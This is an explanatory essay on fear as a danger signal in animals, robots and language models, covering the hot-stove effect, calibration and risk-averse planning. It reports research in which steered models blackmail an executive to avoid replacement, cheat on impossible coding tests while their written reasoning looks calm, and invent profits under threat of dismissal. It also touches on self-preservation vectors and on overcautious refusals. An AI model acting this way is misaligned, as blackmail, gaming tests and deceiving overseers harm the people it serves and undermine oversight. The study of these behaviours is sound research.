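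A low number of deaths doesn't by itself prove that people fear snakes too much. Few Americans die from snake bites partly because few encounter snakes, and those who do usually keep away. The danger per encounter would be a better measure. But how often people encounter each threat doesn't help explain why they fear spiders more than cars, since they encounter both all the time.

People readily fear certain things, such as snakes, because of their ancestry, which a robot doesn't share. But a robot does need some expectations before it has data of its own, and these can go out of date. If its designers train it on records from ten years ago, it may be wary of a street that no longer floods and careless about a new street that does. A machine trained on human writing may also acquire human fears from the text.

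The human body causes errors that have even less to do with the task. Nesse notes that tense muscles help someone about to run but only make a nervous speaker tremble. The speaker's body is preparing for the wrong danger. If a robot's motors shook whenever it predicted a bad outcome, the shaking would be a design flaw.

### Avoidance that prevents correction

People who avoid what they fear don't find out when it is safe. Nesse says that most of his patients with snake phobias had never encountered a snake in the wild, so they had no chance to learn which were harmless.

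Jerker Denrell and James March, who studied how organisations learn, described the general problem in 2001 and called it the hot-stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either.

The effect doesn't require fear. Suppose the delivery robot can cross a park or go round by road. The road always gives a reward of 4. The park gives 10 on nine trips out of ten, but on the other trip the robot gets stuck in mud and loses 30, for an average of 6. The robot isn't given the park's figures. It tries the park first and keeps using it as long as its own trips there average more than 4.

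If the robot gets stuck for the first time on trip n, its average becomes

(10 × (n − 1) − 30) / n = 10 − 40/n.

This is below 4 if n is 6 or less. The chance of getting stuck at least once in the first six trips is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, so nearly half of such robots will abandon the better route early and never return to it. Their estimates will stay wrong because they have stopped collecting evidence.

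The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If the park were worse than the road but the robot's first few trips through it went well, the robot would keep crossing the park and eventually discover how bad it was. Across many robots and routes, the errors that last will mostly be ones of too much caution.

The cause is the task combined with limited data, since the robot learns only about the routes it chooses. It could reduce the problem by occasionally trying the park again, but each attempt risks another loss, and if the loss were destruction instead of mud, it could risk very few attempts. Nesse cites models in which an unlucky run of events leaves some animals with lasting, harmful responses even though they learn normally.

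Repeated fear can make this worse. Nesse argues that an animal that is often afraid is probably in a dangerous place, so it makes sense for repeated fear to make the animal easier to frighten. But then harmless things frighten it more often, which makes it even easier to frighten.

A robot could get into the same loop if it saved the images from every alarm and used them all as examples of danger. Each false alarm at a puddle would teach it that puddles are dangerous and make the next false alarm more likely. To avoid this, the robot would need to record whether the water was actually deep, and it can't find that out if it always turns back.

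## Fear-like representations in language models

A language model may acquire something like fear without anyone designing it, because it learns from human writing. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. A frightened character in a novel is more likely to bolt the door than a calm one, so representing how characters feel helps the model make better predictions. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to play one character, a helpful assistant, but can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation. In situations the developer didn't cover, the model may draw on what it learned about people, including how they behave when they are afraid.

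Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They conclude that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that it sometimes behaves as an emotional person would and that internal representations of emotion concepts help cause this behaviour. They don't claim that it feels anything.

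### Finding 171 emotion vectors

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. An emotion vector is a direction in these activations that corresponds to an emotion concept. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted 171 of them, from "afraid" to "worthless", as follows:

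1. For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it.
2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations across all 1,200 stories for that emotion. They left out the start of each story, where the emotion might not be clear yet.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left whatever was distinctive about this one.
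4. They removed the main patterns of activation found in emotionally neutral conversations.

They could then check how active "afraid" was at any point in a text by measuring how far the activations pointed in its direction.

Reading an emotion from a model's activations is weak evidence on its own. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats this part of the study with static word vectors, which represent each word by the same numbers in every context. Averaging these vectors also identifies the emotion in stories that never name it. One of Claude's stories about desperation features a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest, and words for such events often appear near "desperate" in ordinary text. Better evidence would come from changing the danger while keeping the words almost the same, or from altering the model's activations and observing its behavior.

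### A signal that follows the text

In one test, a user tells Claude that they took Tylenol, all their pain is gone, they feel great, and they want help getting more. The stated dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. In the early layers, the activations show no clear systematic difference between the two doses. In later layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for the higher dose, especially just before Claude begins its reply. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a similar prompt with a range of doses. As the dose becomes more dangerous, "afraid" rises and "calm" falls.

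The two prompts differ by only one digit, and the user sounds equally cheerful in both, so simple word associations are a poor explanation for the change in the vector. The vector seems to reflect the model's assessment of the situation. It rises with expected harm, which is the first half of what makes a danger signal. The harm would come to the user, so the better human comparison is a parent's fear for a child.

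Related vectors became active in less dramatic situations. During training, the "panicked" vector was active when the screen froze or the data didn't add up while the model was working on a task. "Hysterical" and "paranoid" were active when the model repeatedly checked the same answer. "Afraid" was active while Claude considered whether a user who wrote nonsensical technical jargon might be unwell.

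The vectors mostly reflect emotions relevant to the current passage and whoever it concerns. In a test scenario with fictional office emails, activation of the "desperate" vector rose when Claude read a message from an executive begging a colleague to keep his affair secret, and again later when Claude reasoned about its own position. The same vectors represent the emotions of characters in stories. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate directions for the emotions of the person speaking and the other person in the conversation, but none specific to the assistant.

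They also searched for a lasting emotional state. They wrote dialogues in which a character hid an emotion or talked about something else, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activations. The classifier chose among 15 emotions and was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a form that this method can't detect.

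Claude may not need a stored fear-like state, because it can look back at earlier text whenever it produces a new token. The delivery robot's alarm stores a number that fades over several minutes. Claude is more like a robot that stores no such number and instead recalculates its alarm from its log before every movement.

Most of these representations seem to come from pretraining. The researchers used the same vectors on the version of the model from before post-training and found broadly similar patterns. Post-training shifted activity towards "brooding", "gloomy" and "vulnerable", and away from "playful" and "spiteful". When asked about possibly being retired by Anthropic, the earlier version replied that it had no strong fear of being shut down, while the post-trained version described "something unsettling about obsolescence".

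### Steering towards blackmail and cheating

To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers used steering, which means adding or subtracting a vector while the model runs:

new activations = old activations + s × typical size of activations × emotion direction

At a strength s of 0.05, the addition is 5% of the activations' typical size. A negative s subtracts the vector.

In the blackmail test, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The table gives the results for one version of this scenario.

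| Steering at strength 0.05 | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |

These figures come from an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The released model recognises too often that it is being tested, and never blackmails anyone in this scenario. The table is therefore evidence of what the vectors can do, but it is a poor guide to how often the released model would blackmail someone.

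Desperation also differs from fear. A gambler who has lost everything, for example, may be desperate but have nothing left to fear. The two overlap in this test, however, because when "desperate" was added, the model wrote that threatening the executive was its only chance to survive.

Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so a negative emotion alone wasn't enough to cause it. Adding "angry" increased blackmail at low strength but not at high strength, where the model instead exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

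The result for "nervous", which is closer to fear, was the opposite of the result for "desperate". Subtracting "nervous" made blackmail more common, and the model's reasoning then showed few moral reservations. Nervousness seems to have restrained the model, much as fear would normally have stopped S.M. from reaching for the tarantula. But subtracting "nervous" may amount to adding confidence, and the steered model did sound confident, so the result doesn't show that anything like fear had restrained the model.

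The researchers found a similar pattern in cheating. They gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they raised the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1, the share of runs in which the model cheated rose from about 5% to about 70%. Raising "calm" over the same range reduced the share from about 65% to about 10%.

One task required the model to add up a long list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so the model could pass by using a shortcut formula that gives wrong answers for other lists. Without steering, it did this in 30% of runs. During one such run, "desperate" rose as the model's attempts failed and fell after the cheat passed the tests. With "desperate" added at 0.05, the model cheated every time. In the example Sofroniew and colleagues give, its written reasoning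 showed no clear sign of desperation, so an overseer who read only the text would have missed the state that was influencing the model.

Sofroniew and colleagues say much less about the "afraid" representation. It becomes active when a user reports that someone is breaking into their flat and their phone is nearly dead. Adding it made the model harsher towards users who said implausible things, and had mixed effects on how readily the model agreed with them. The researchers don't single it out when discussing the blackmail results. The study's most striking numbers are about desperation and calm, so they are only indirect evidence about fear.

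### Goldenberg and Gross's objection

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, accept that a machine could have emotions without a body or conscious feelings. They require instead that it interpret situations flexibly and that its interpretation reorganise how it processes information. This reorganisation is close to fear's broad role, with lasting changes to attention, speed of decision and motivation. They think Claude partly meets the first requirement but fails the second. In their view, an emotion vector changes what Claude writes in the same way as any other feature of the text.

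They also doubt that a consistent "afraid" vector is good evidence of fear. Brain imaging suggests that an emotion such as fear has no single pattern that recurs across people and occasions, so a stable vector looks to them more like the meaning of a word. This part of the objection is weak because each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and an average can be stable even if the individual cases vary widely. The study also involved only one model, so it couldn't have found differences between individuals.

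The claim about attention needs more evidence on both sides. Goldenberg and Gross point out that every pass through the network has the same fixed structure. But that structure includes a mechanism, also called attention, that weights earlier tokens according to the activations. Adding a vector in one layer can change those weights in later layers, so a fear vector could in principle make the model concentrate on a threat. Testing this would require measuring the weights, because the blackmail and cheating rates measure only what the model did.

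Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 gives an informal example, in which the model played a Pokémon video game. When its team was close to defeat, its reasoning repeatedly returned to the need to heal or escape, and for stretches it stopped using a route-finding tool it had used before. Google called this simulated panic. The behaviour resembles narrowed attention, and it made the model play worse. But Google observed only behaviour, and a long run of repetitive text might have caused the lapses without any fear-like state.

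A model can also make decisions faster or slower by writing fewer or more tokens of reasoning before it answers, though it does the same amount of computation for each token. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered a small model, Qwen3-8B, along three dimensions psychologists use to describe emotions: valence (how pleasant the emotion is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much in control the person feels). They report that on reasoning problems, excessive activation tended to make the model stop reasoning too early.

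They then built an agent from the same model, with separate parts to make, judge and carry out plans. Low valence and low dominance made the agent reject its own plans more often. It replanned 37.6% less often with positive dominance than with negative dominance. Fear is usually described as unpleasant (low valence), intense (high arousal) and low in control (low dominance), so parts of it may be able to interrupt a plan, as Simon's argument requires. But moderately high arousal reduced replanning by 46% compared with a neutral state. The dimensions that make up fear therefore had opposing effects on replanning, and Sun and colleagues didn't steer with fear itself.

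Their safety results are similarly mixed. A mildly negative valence cut the probability of harmful, biased or invented output by 52.7%. Lower arousal also cut it, by 21.7%, although fear normally involves higher arousal. High dominance brought the largest reduction, 68.3%, but at that setting the model often avoided such output by giving a generic refusal.

Sofroniew and colleagues' evidence on motivation is harder to dismiss. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Adding "hostile" while Claude read about an activity lowered its score by 303 points on average. On the standard Elo scale, a drop of that size reduces an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50% to about 15%. Adding "blissful" raised scores by 212 points. Few details in a prompt would shift choices among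 unrelated activities in the same direction as the matching emotion would in a person. This weakens an objection Goldenberg and Gross could raise, that any detail in a prompt can change a choice.

Their objection is strongest on how long the effects last. In the blackmail test, the researchers added the vector throughout the run. The 72% result shows how a lasting state of desperation would affect the model, but it doesn't show that the model has lasting states of its own. Without steering, the vectors' activation rises and falls with the text. Even the rise during the programming task could be a fresh response to each failed test.

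Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that persistence may be the wrong thing to look for in a system that can consult its earlier text at any time. A functionalist could agree if consulting the text had the same lasting effects as a stored state. Zare doesn't count looking up an old event as emotional continuity, and concludes that the best current evidence supports the existence of emotion concepts but not of complete artificial emotions.

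### Fear and gambling

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested fear itself more directly in *Sparks of Rationality*, offering models gambling choices such as $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100. They made a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, fearful either by prompting it to simulate fear or by adding a fear vector to its activations.

Without the fear prompt or the vector, the model closely followed expected value, taking the gamble when it had the better average payoff and switching sharply to the certain sum when it didn't. Fear prompts, even for mild fear, stopped it gambling almost entirely, however good the odds. The vector made it more cautious by degrees, and it still gambled more often when the average payoff was better. An anger prompt made it accept gambles with a worse average payoff than the certain sum. Fear and anger also have opposite effects on risk-taking in people.

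Tak and colleagues describe these choices with a formula that allows for two kinds of caution:

value of the gamble = w(p) × G^ρ

value of the certain sum = S^ρ

G is the prize, S is the certain sum, w(p) is the weight the model gives to a probability p, and the exponent ρ sets how strongly a sum's value rises with its size. The model is risk-neutral when w(p) = p and ρ = 1, and the unsteered model came close to this. Fear lowered ρ, so large prizes counted for less, and it also lowered the weight on the chance of winning. In the example, the model would prefer the certain $5 if ρ fell below about 0.77, or if ρ stayed at 1 but a 10% chance counted as less than 5%.

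The fear vector thus made the model act as if good outcomes were less likely than it had been told. It also made the model more sensitive to losses. When offered an even chance of winning one sum or losing another, the unsteered model showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains. With the vector, it required something extra to accept any possible loss. With the fear prompt, it rejected every such gamble.

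The extreme caution under the prompt may be a performance. In Tak and colleagues' illustration, the prompted model calculates that the gamble has the better expected value, then declines it because the user wants to see fear. The model with the vector writes agitated text about shaking and a dark sky, then avoids the risk. The prompted model's choices are weak evidence for any fear-like state beyond its understanding of the word "fear".

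Removing fear wouldn't remove every departure from expected value. Even without steering, and so without added fear, the model strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance that the researchers had matched to it in expected value. People often do the same.

### Models facing predators and dismissal

A game with a simulated predator comes closer to the situations in which animals need fear. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg et al., 2026) compared 100 agents based on Llama-3.3-70B with 764 people. Each player chose one of nine locations. The reward increased from one location to the next, but so did the risk that a predator would catch the player and take a fixed amount. Players knew the rewards but had to learn the risks from experience.

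| Players, in the second half of the solo rounds | Average location | Share of rounds caught | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.94 | 33% | 11.40 |
| Model, no description of its attitude to risk | 4.26 | 24% | 11.62 |
| Model described as averse to risk | 3.11 | 15% | 7.70 |
| Model described as risk-seeking | 7.18 | 58% | 14.68 |

The model with no such description was more cautious than people but earned about as much, so its caution doesn't look like an error. It kept further back from the more dangerous of two predators: its average location was 3.49 with that predator and 5.01 with the other. So it had learned about the danger from experience and acted on what it learned, which is enough for risk perception. Describing the model as averse to risk reduced its reward by about a third.

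Okada and colleagues didn't measure emotion vectors, so their results fit a model that used something like fear as well as they fit one that only tracked the odds. The stakes were also lower than with a real predator, for both people and the model, because being caught only reduced a player's score.

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) threatened the models themselves. They had four models manage a fictional company's accounts and told them that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported the profitable years accurately. In the last of three loss-making years, three of the models invented a profit in four runs out of five. This difference doesn't prove that the threat caused the dishonesty, because the models had no loss to hide in the profitable years.

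Lu and colleagues did, however, extract a vector for self-preservation and found that adjusting it changed how often a model chose harmful ways to survive. This vector might represent instrumental self-preservation, which doesn't require fear.

### Through fear or alongside it

These studies do not show whether a language model perceives risk through its fear-like states or merely has them alongside its perception of risk. In the first case, the information that a dose is dangerous affects the model's decision through vectors such as "terrified", and the model would be less cautious without them. In the second, the model recognises the danger in some other way, and the vectors either influence its decision further or affect only its tone.

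The order of events in the Tylenol test somewhat supports the second view. "Terrified" separates the two doses only in later layers, once the model has combined the number with the rest of the message. Some other part of the computation must have established that 8,000 mg is a lot of Tylenol. This doesn't rule out the first view, because a person also has to see a snake before fearing it, and the fear may still cause them to step back.

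The gambling results suggest that a model can calculate a stated risk without added fear. But an unsteered model's fear vector may still be active at an ordinary level, as a healthy person's amygdala is at rest.

Steering can change what a model asserts about danger as well as how it sounds. One user in Sofroniew and colleagues' tests believed that their paintings predicted the future and had become scared to paint disasters. By default, Claude politely doubted this and suggested a way to test it. With the "calm" vector subtracted, it declared that the user was having a mental breakdown and needed a psychiatrist immediately. With the "loving" vector added, it encouraged the belief. If the belief was a sign of mild trouble, the first steered response was something like a false alarm and the second something like a miss. These are single examples at high steering strength, but they are hard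 to explain if the vectors affect only tone.

Most plausibly, both views are partly right. The models can assess many risks without emotion vectors, but these vectors can then bias the assessment or the resulting choice. Adding a vector shows only that it can have such an effect, and researchers would have to remove it to find out whether the model depends on it.

Researchers could subtract the vectors for "afraid", "terrified" and closely related emotions while the model processes the 8,000 mg message, then check whether it still identifies the dose as dangerous and whether it helps the user get more. If it recognised the danger and refused to help, it would not have needed those vectors for this risk. If it recognised the danger but helped anyway, it would resemble the gambling patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose from them. If it no longer recognised the danger, the vectors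 would have been part of how it perceived risk.

That last result would be hard to interpret, because the direction for "terrified" may overlap with a direction for danger. Subtracting it could remove the model's information about what is harmful along with anything that resembles fear. Researchers would need texts that contain one without the other, such as a horror film review that uses fearful language but describes no real danger, and a chemical safety sheet that lists lethal doses in neutral language.

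## Adjusting a danger signal to avoid fear's errors

People have little control over when their fear starts or how long it lasts. A designer can set both for a robot's alarm, along with how the robot interprets the alarm, how heavily it weighs bad outcomes, and whose safety it protects. Adjusting each setting can remove some of fear's errors, but usually has a drawback.

### Reading the alarm as a probability

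An output of 0.5 from the delivery robot's alarm may mean something very different from an even chance of deep water if the alarm was trained, as Lipton and colleagues trained theirs, on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. Designers have good reason to balance the data this way. If only 1% of pools are deep, a classifier that calls every pool shallow is right 99% of the time but never detects a deep one.

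Suppose a city has 10,000 pools, of which 100 are deep and 9,900 are shallow, and a smooth, dark surface appears on 20% of each kind. In a training set with 100 pools of each kind, 20 deep pools and 20 shallow ones have that surface, so the classifier learns to output a risk of 50%. In the city, 20 deep pools and 1,980 shallow ones have it, so the true risk is 20 in 2,000, or 1%.

If F is the classifier's output and b is the real share of dangerous states, the correction is

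true risk = F × b / (F × b + (1 − F) × (1 − b)).

When b is 1%, an output of 0.1 corresponds to a risk of about 0.1%, an output of 0.9 to about 8%, and an output of 0.99 to 50%. The lowest of these outputs is about 90 times the actual risk and the highest is only about twice the risk, so dividing every output by the same number wouldn't correct them.

The error matters most when another part of the robot uses the number. If a flood counts as a loss of 500 and the planner treats 0.5 as a probability, it calculates an expected loss of 250 from crossing, when the true risk of 1% gives a loss of 5. But an alarm that only stops the robot at 0.5 may need no correction. If a flood is 100 times as bad as a stop, the robot should stop at a true risk of 1%, which is the risk at which the alarm already stops it. Training on equal numbers of flood and non-flood examples has already made this robot cautious,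 so a designer who also gives floods extra weight may be counting their severity twice.

The correction requires knowing b, which changes with the weather. In a storm that makes 10% of pools deep, an output of 0.5 means a 10% risk. The formula also assumes that deep pools look the same in the city as they did in training. Even a well-calibrated signal can be useless. If 1% of pools are deep, a robot that reports 1% for every pool is right on average, but it can't tell which pools to avoid.

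### Keeping caution out of the estimate

Frightened people tend to overestimate danger, but Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson pointed out in 2010 that cautious behaviour doesn't require exaggerated beliefs. When a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, an agent that follows the smoke-detector principle can flee from a danger it correctly considers unlikely. James Marshall and colleagues similarly argued in 2013 that an evolutionary account of biased beliefs has to explain why the animal couldn't simply act cautiously on accurate ones.

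Two robots should each stop when the risk of deep water exceeds 1%. The first estimates the risk accurately and stops when its estimate exceeds 1%. The second multiplies the same estimate by 50 and stops when the inflated figure exceeds 50%, so both robots stop at the same pools.

Their owner then fits waterproof motors, so that a flood is only ten times as bad as a stop. The first robot can raise its threshold to 10%. The second keeps stopping at a true risk of 1% until someone finds that it multiplies the risk by 50. It also reports that 1% risk of deep water to the city's drainage engineers as 50%, so they may send a crew to the wrong street.

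Behaviour alone may not reveal whether an agent is cautious because it expects more danger or because it gives more weight to the worst outcomes. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* models mice that explore in bouts, some of them short and cautious, and the data couldn't separate these two explanations. An engineer can look up a robot's estimate of the danger, as long as the design stores it separately from the decision.

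An agent with limited resources might still need exaggerated risk estimates. If the robot has a braking unit that responds only to risks above 50% and can't be changed, its designers can make the robot careful only by inflating the estimates they feed into the unit. A robot with no time to work out how much harm a flood would do today might also do well with an estimate that already includes a fixed allowance for that harm. Both arrangements work as long as the stakes stay the same.

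Raising a danger estimate can make it more accurate. A robot that has made 300 crossings without a flood has an observed flood frequency of zero, which is plainly too low an estimate of the risk. If its designers start the count with one imaginary flood and one imaginary safe crossing, the estimate becomes 1 in 302, or about 0.3%. This roughly corrects for limited data, and the imaginary flood affects the estimate less as real crossings accumulate.

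### Caution that compounds

A robot with accurate estimates can still be far too cautious if it weighs the worst cases at every step. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* distinguishes two ways of using CVaR in a sequence of choices. Precommitted CVaR fixes the level of risk at the first choice and applies it to the sequence as a whole, while nested CVaR applies the same level again at every step.

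The difference can be large. Suppose the underpass floods only if the drain is blocked, the pump fails and the rain continues, each with an independent probability of 20%. The robot finds out about them one after another and can't turn back once it sets off. The chance of a flood is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If a flood gives a reward of −500 and a safe crossing gives a reward of 10, the average reward for crossing is 5.92.

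Under precommitted CVaR at 5%, floods make up 16% of the worst cases, and the crossing is worth −71.6. Under nested CVaR at 5%, the robot first considers the worst 5% of what could happen to the drain. Since the drain has a 20% chance of being blocked, it is blocked in all of those cases. The same happens with the pump and the rain, so the robot treats the flood as certain and values the crossing at −500. It would rather cancel the delivery, which is worth −100, than accept a flood risk of less than 1%.

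In return, a planner that uses nested CVaR applies the later rule when it makes the plan, so it doesn't decide in the morning to use the underpass and then refuse on arrival. The designer can also relax the level, for example to the worst half of cases at each step. The robot then treats each mishap as 40% likely and the flood as 6.4% likely.

Christopher Gagne and Peter Dayan have used CVaR to study human anxiety. According to *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, they applied a CVaR model to choices in a two-step task and found that many participants were highly risk-averse. Psychologists designed the task to study how people learn and plan, so the result suggests that some apparent failures of planning may be caution. But a model that fits people's choices doesn't show that their brains calculate CVaR.

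Gagne and Dayan also relate worry to planning that an agent does while it has no decision to make. A robot could usefully do something similar while it charges overnight, simulating floods to improve its plans for them, since real floods are too rare to practise on. But if it counted each simulated flood as evidence about how often floods happen, its estimate of the risk would rise every night without any new information about the city. Its designers would have to exclude simulated floods from that estimate.

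### Neurosis in a grid world

*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) lists 14 ways a robot that plans routes across a grid might behave neurotically, and proposes a repair for each. Here, neurotic behaviour follows from the robot's internal logic but looks counterproductive to someone who can see the real situation. Four of the 14 most directly concern caution.

| Behaviour | Cause | Proposed repair |
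|---|---|---|
| Hypervigilance: the robot keeps stopping to reconsider | Two routes are nearly equal, and small updates keep changing their order | Allow a limited number of pauses, then commit to several steps |
| Policy oscillation: it switches between a short, risky route and a long, safe one | Its caution jumps after a threat and then fades | Smooth the changes, and set a higher threshold for becoming cautious than for relaxing |
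| Exploration paralysis: it won't leave the area it knows | The penalty for uncertainty is too high | Reward new information, and lower the penalty where little harm occurs |
| Metric mismatch: routes turn out harder than predicted | The model leaves something out, such as ice | Compare predicted and actual costs, and correct the model |

Howard gives no measured results for any of the repairs, so we don't know which ones work. The repairs also have drawbacks. For example, a robot that has committed to its next five steps may pass up a better route. Howard would let the robot break the commitment if it detects a danger, a large improvement or something genuinely new.

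Many of the 14 behaviours can occur without a danger signal. For example, a robot can keep switching between two safe corridors because their lengths differ by only 1% and it replans at every moment, so removing its danger signal wouldn't help.

The one problem Howard simulated does resemble fear. An agent moved around a 10 × 10 grid looking for food, some of it poisonous. After a bad meal it left a trail of bad memories, which counted against those squares in later plans. In one example it took 12 moves to reach food it could have reached in 10. In another it went to food five moves away and ignored food four moves away. Howard calls this phobic avoidance.

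Both detours are small, and the simulation doesn't show that they were mistakes. The printed costs for the first detour are also hard to interpret, because they include 8.2 for bad memories on the longer route and nothing on the shorter one, although more bad memory lay along the shorter route. The simulation does show that an agent can see the whole map and still avoid the shortest route because of what happened there before.

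Howard thinks the individual repairs treat symptoms. To help engineers find the underlying fault, he proposes a program that evolves new test worlds and keeps those that provoke the agent's worst behaviour. He suggests this for future work, along with deliberately re-testing options the agent has learned to avoid.

### Testing a fear again

An agent loses little by re-testing when the feared outcome is mild. The robot that gave up crossing the park after getting stuck in mud, a case of the hot-stove effect, could try the park again on one trip in 20. If the park were as bad as it seemed, with an average reward of 0 against 4 for the road, these trips would lower the robot's average reward per trip by 0.2. If the park's true average were 6, the robot would eventually gain 2 more per trip than by taking the road.

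A fatal danger is much harder to re-test. A run of 300 safe crossings would be fairly good evidence that the risk per crossing is below 1%, because a robot facing a 1% risk each time would probably not survive that many. But if the risk is 1%, the test will probably destroy the robot, and it can't make up for that loss with good results later, as it could with the mud.

The robot can look for evidence without putting itself at risk. It could read a depth gauge, watch other vehicles cross, or practise in a simulator. But the simulator may model water inaccurately, and a lorry may get through a pool that would flood a delivery robot. The robot could also edge into the water and stop when its wheels get wet, which helps only if the ground slopes gently.

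A fleet can spread the risk. If 300 robots crossed once each and shared their records, they would learn as much as one robot that crossed 300 times. If each crossing carried a 1% risk of losing the robot, the owner should expect to lose three. That might be acceptable if it opened a route for thousands of deliveries, but not if each robot carried a passenger. When a test would risk too much harm, the designer may have to accept that the agent will keep avoiding something safe.

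### Calming a language model

Designers can't directly adjust a danger signal in a language model, because nobody built one into it. But researchers have tried to change models' fear-like behaviour with prompts and further training.

Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire for people, which has 20 items, such as "I am tense", and scores from 20 to 80. Without any other text, GPT-4 averaged 30.8, which would count as low anxiety or none in a person. After first-person accounts of traumatic events, such as a car accident or an ambush, it averaged 67.8. Adding a relaxation exercise after the trauma story brought the average down to 44.4, removing a little under two-thirds of the increase. Neutral texts raised or lowered the score less.

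GPT-4 was probably not in an anxious state that the exercises relieved. Ben-Zion and colleagues put each question to the model separately, with the story and the exercise attached, so no mood could carry over from one answer to the next. The model may also have answered as the narrator of the story, who had good reason to be tense. The researchers call "state anxiety" a metaphor, and they did not measure the model's activations or its behaviour in other tasks. Their results show that calming text changes what a model reports about itself. A developer who wants a model to act more sensibly in a crisis would need to test its actions.

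Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, went further by retraining a model and examining its internals. They gave models puzzles, many of them impossible, and rejected every answer. Another model rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. In eight-turn conversations, over 70% of runs with Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or more, and some ended in incoherent expressions of despair. Fewer than 1% of runs scored that high with models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Post-training seems partly responsible, because it increased expressed distress in Gemma but reduced it in two other model families.

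Researchers first trained Gemma on 650 calm responses, which didn't help. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make one more likely and the other less likely. Training on 280 pairs reduced the share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. All the pairs came from number puzzles, but the improvement carried over to other questions and to conversations in which another model tried to provoke fear, for instance by threatening shutdown. Gemma's scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding didn't fall.

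Soligo and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that this training did more than teach Gemma to hide its distress. Retraining only the last 20 layers, where a model selects its words, had little effect, whereas retraining a few middle layers worked nearly as well as retraining all of them. They also measured how strongly activity in the middle layers corresponded to about 1,200 emotion words. In distressed conversations, scores for negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above their usual level in the original model and about 0.5 in the retrained one.

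So something inside the model changed, not only its final choice of words. But the second measurement is still close to expression, because it tracks how ready the model is to produce emotional words. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions would be hard to detect, since researchers have little except the text to check their readings against. This matters because Sofroniew and colleagues' desperate model cheated while its written reasoning sounded composed. A stronger test would be to give the retrained Gemma a task where distress normally leads to cheating and see whether it cheats less.

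The retrained model also recovers poorly. When the researchers started it partway through an extremely distressed response, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated. The training makes the model less likely to become extremely distressed, but doesn't reliably help it recover once it has. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* that light training brings out distress more readily in the original Gemma than in two other models. Running the same test on the retrained Gemma might show how much of the tendency remains.

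It is also unclear whether Gemma, after retraining, keeps whatever use its distress had. Subtracting the "nervous" vector from Claude's activations made blackmail more common, so calming a model can make it less safe. The tests that Gemma passed after retraining don't measure whether it still warns a user about a dangerous dose. Frustration at an impossible puzzle is different from fear of harm, and ideally a developer would reduce the frustration without reducing the fear.

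### What the signal should protect

The moisture sensor on the delivery robot detects danger to the robot's motors. The owner cares about the motors, the parcels and, presumably, the people on the pavement. An alarm that responds to only one of these can be well calibrated and still lead to bad choices.

The roboticist Robert Fisher, in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, argues that an AI should protect itself without fearing death. He notes that his vacuum cleaner returns to its charging station with no sign of panic. A machine with no self-preservation would get damaged needlessly and never go for repairs, but he thinks one with a strong fear of death might take extreme measures to survive. He also thinks a machine has less reason than a human to be afraid, because its owners can back up its mind and replace its body.

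He suggests four ways to keep the survival drive moderate:

1. Build many copies that share their experiences and count as one individual, so that losing one is no threat to the whole.
2. Make the AI treasure humans, much as people treasure their parents.
3. Give it a stronger sense than humans have that its existence is temporary.
4. Give it positive reasons to continue, such as pleasure in learning, in place of a fear of ending.

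The first would suit the fleet at the underpass, since the shared record would survive the loss of three robots. The third could backfire, because an agent that expects to end soon might be as careless as the robot that put little value on its future. Fisher recognises this and says a sense of temporariness must be combined with some drive for self-preservation. He also thinks confidence in being switched on again would remove the fear of being turned off, but it would leave any instrumental reason to stay on.

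For choosing between actions, Fisher proposes a weighted sum:

total = κ₁ × change in people's health + κ₂ × change in people's well-being + κ₃ × change in the agent's mind

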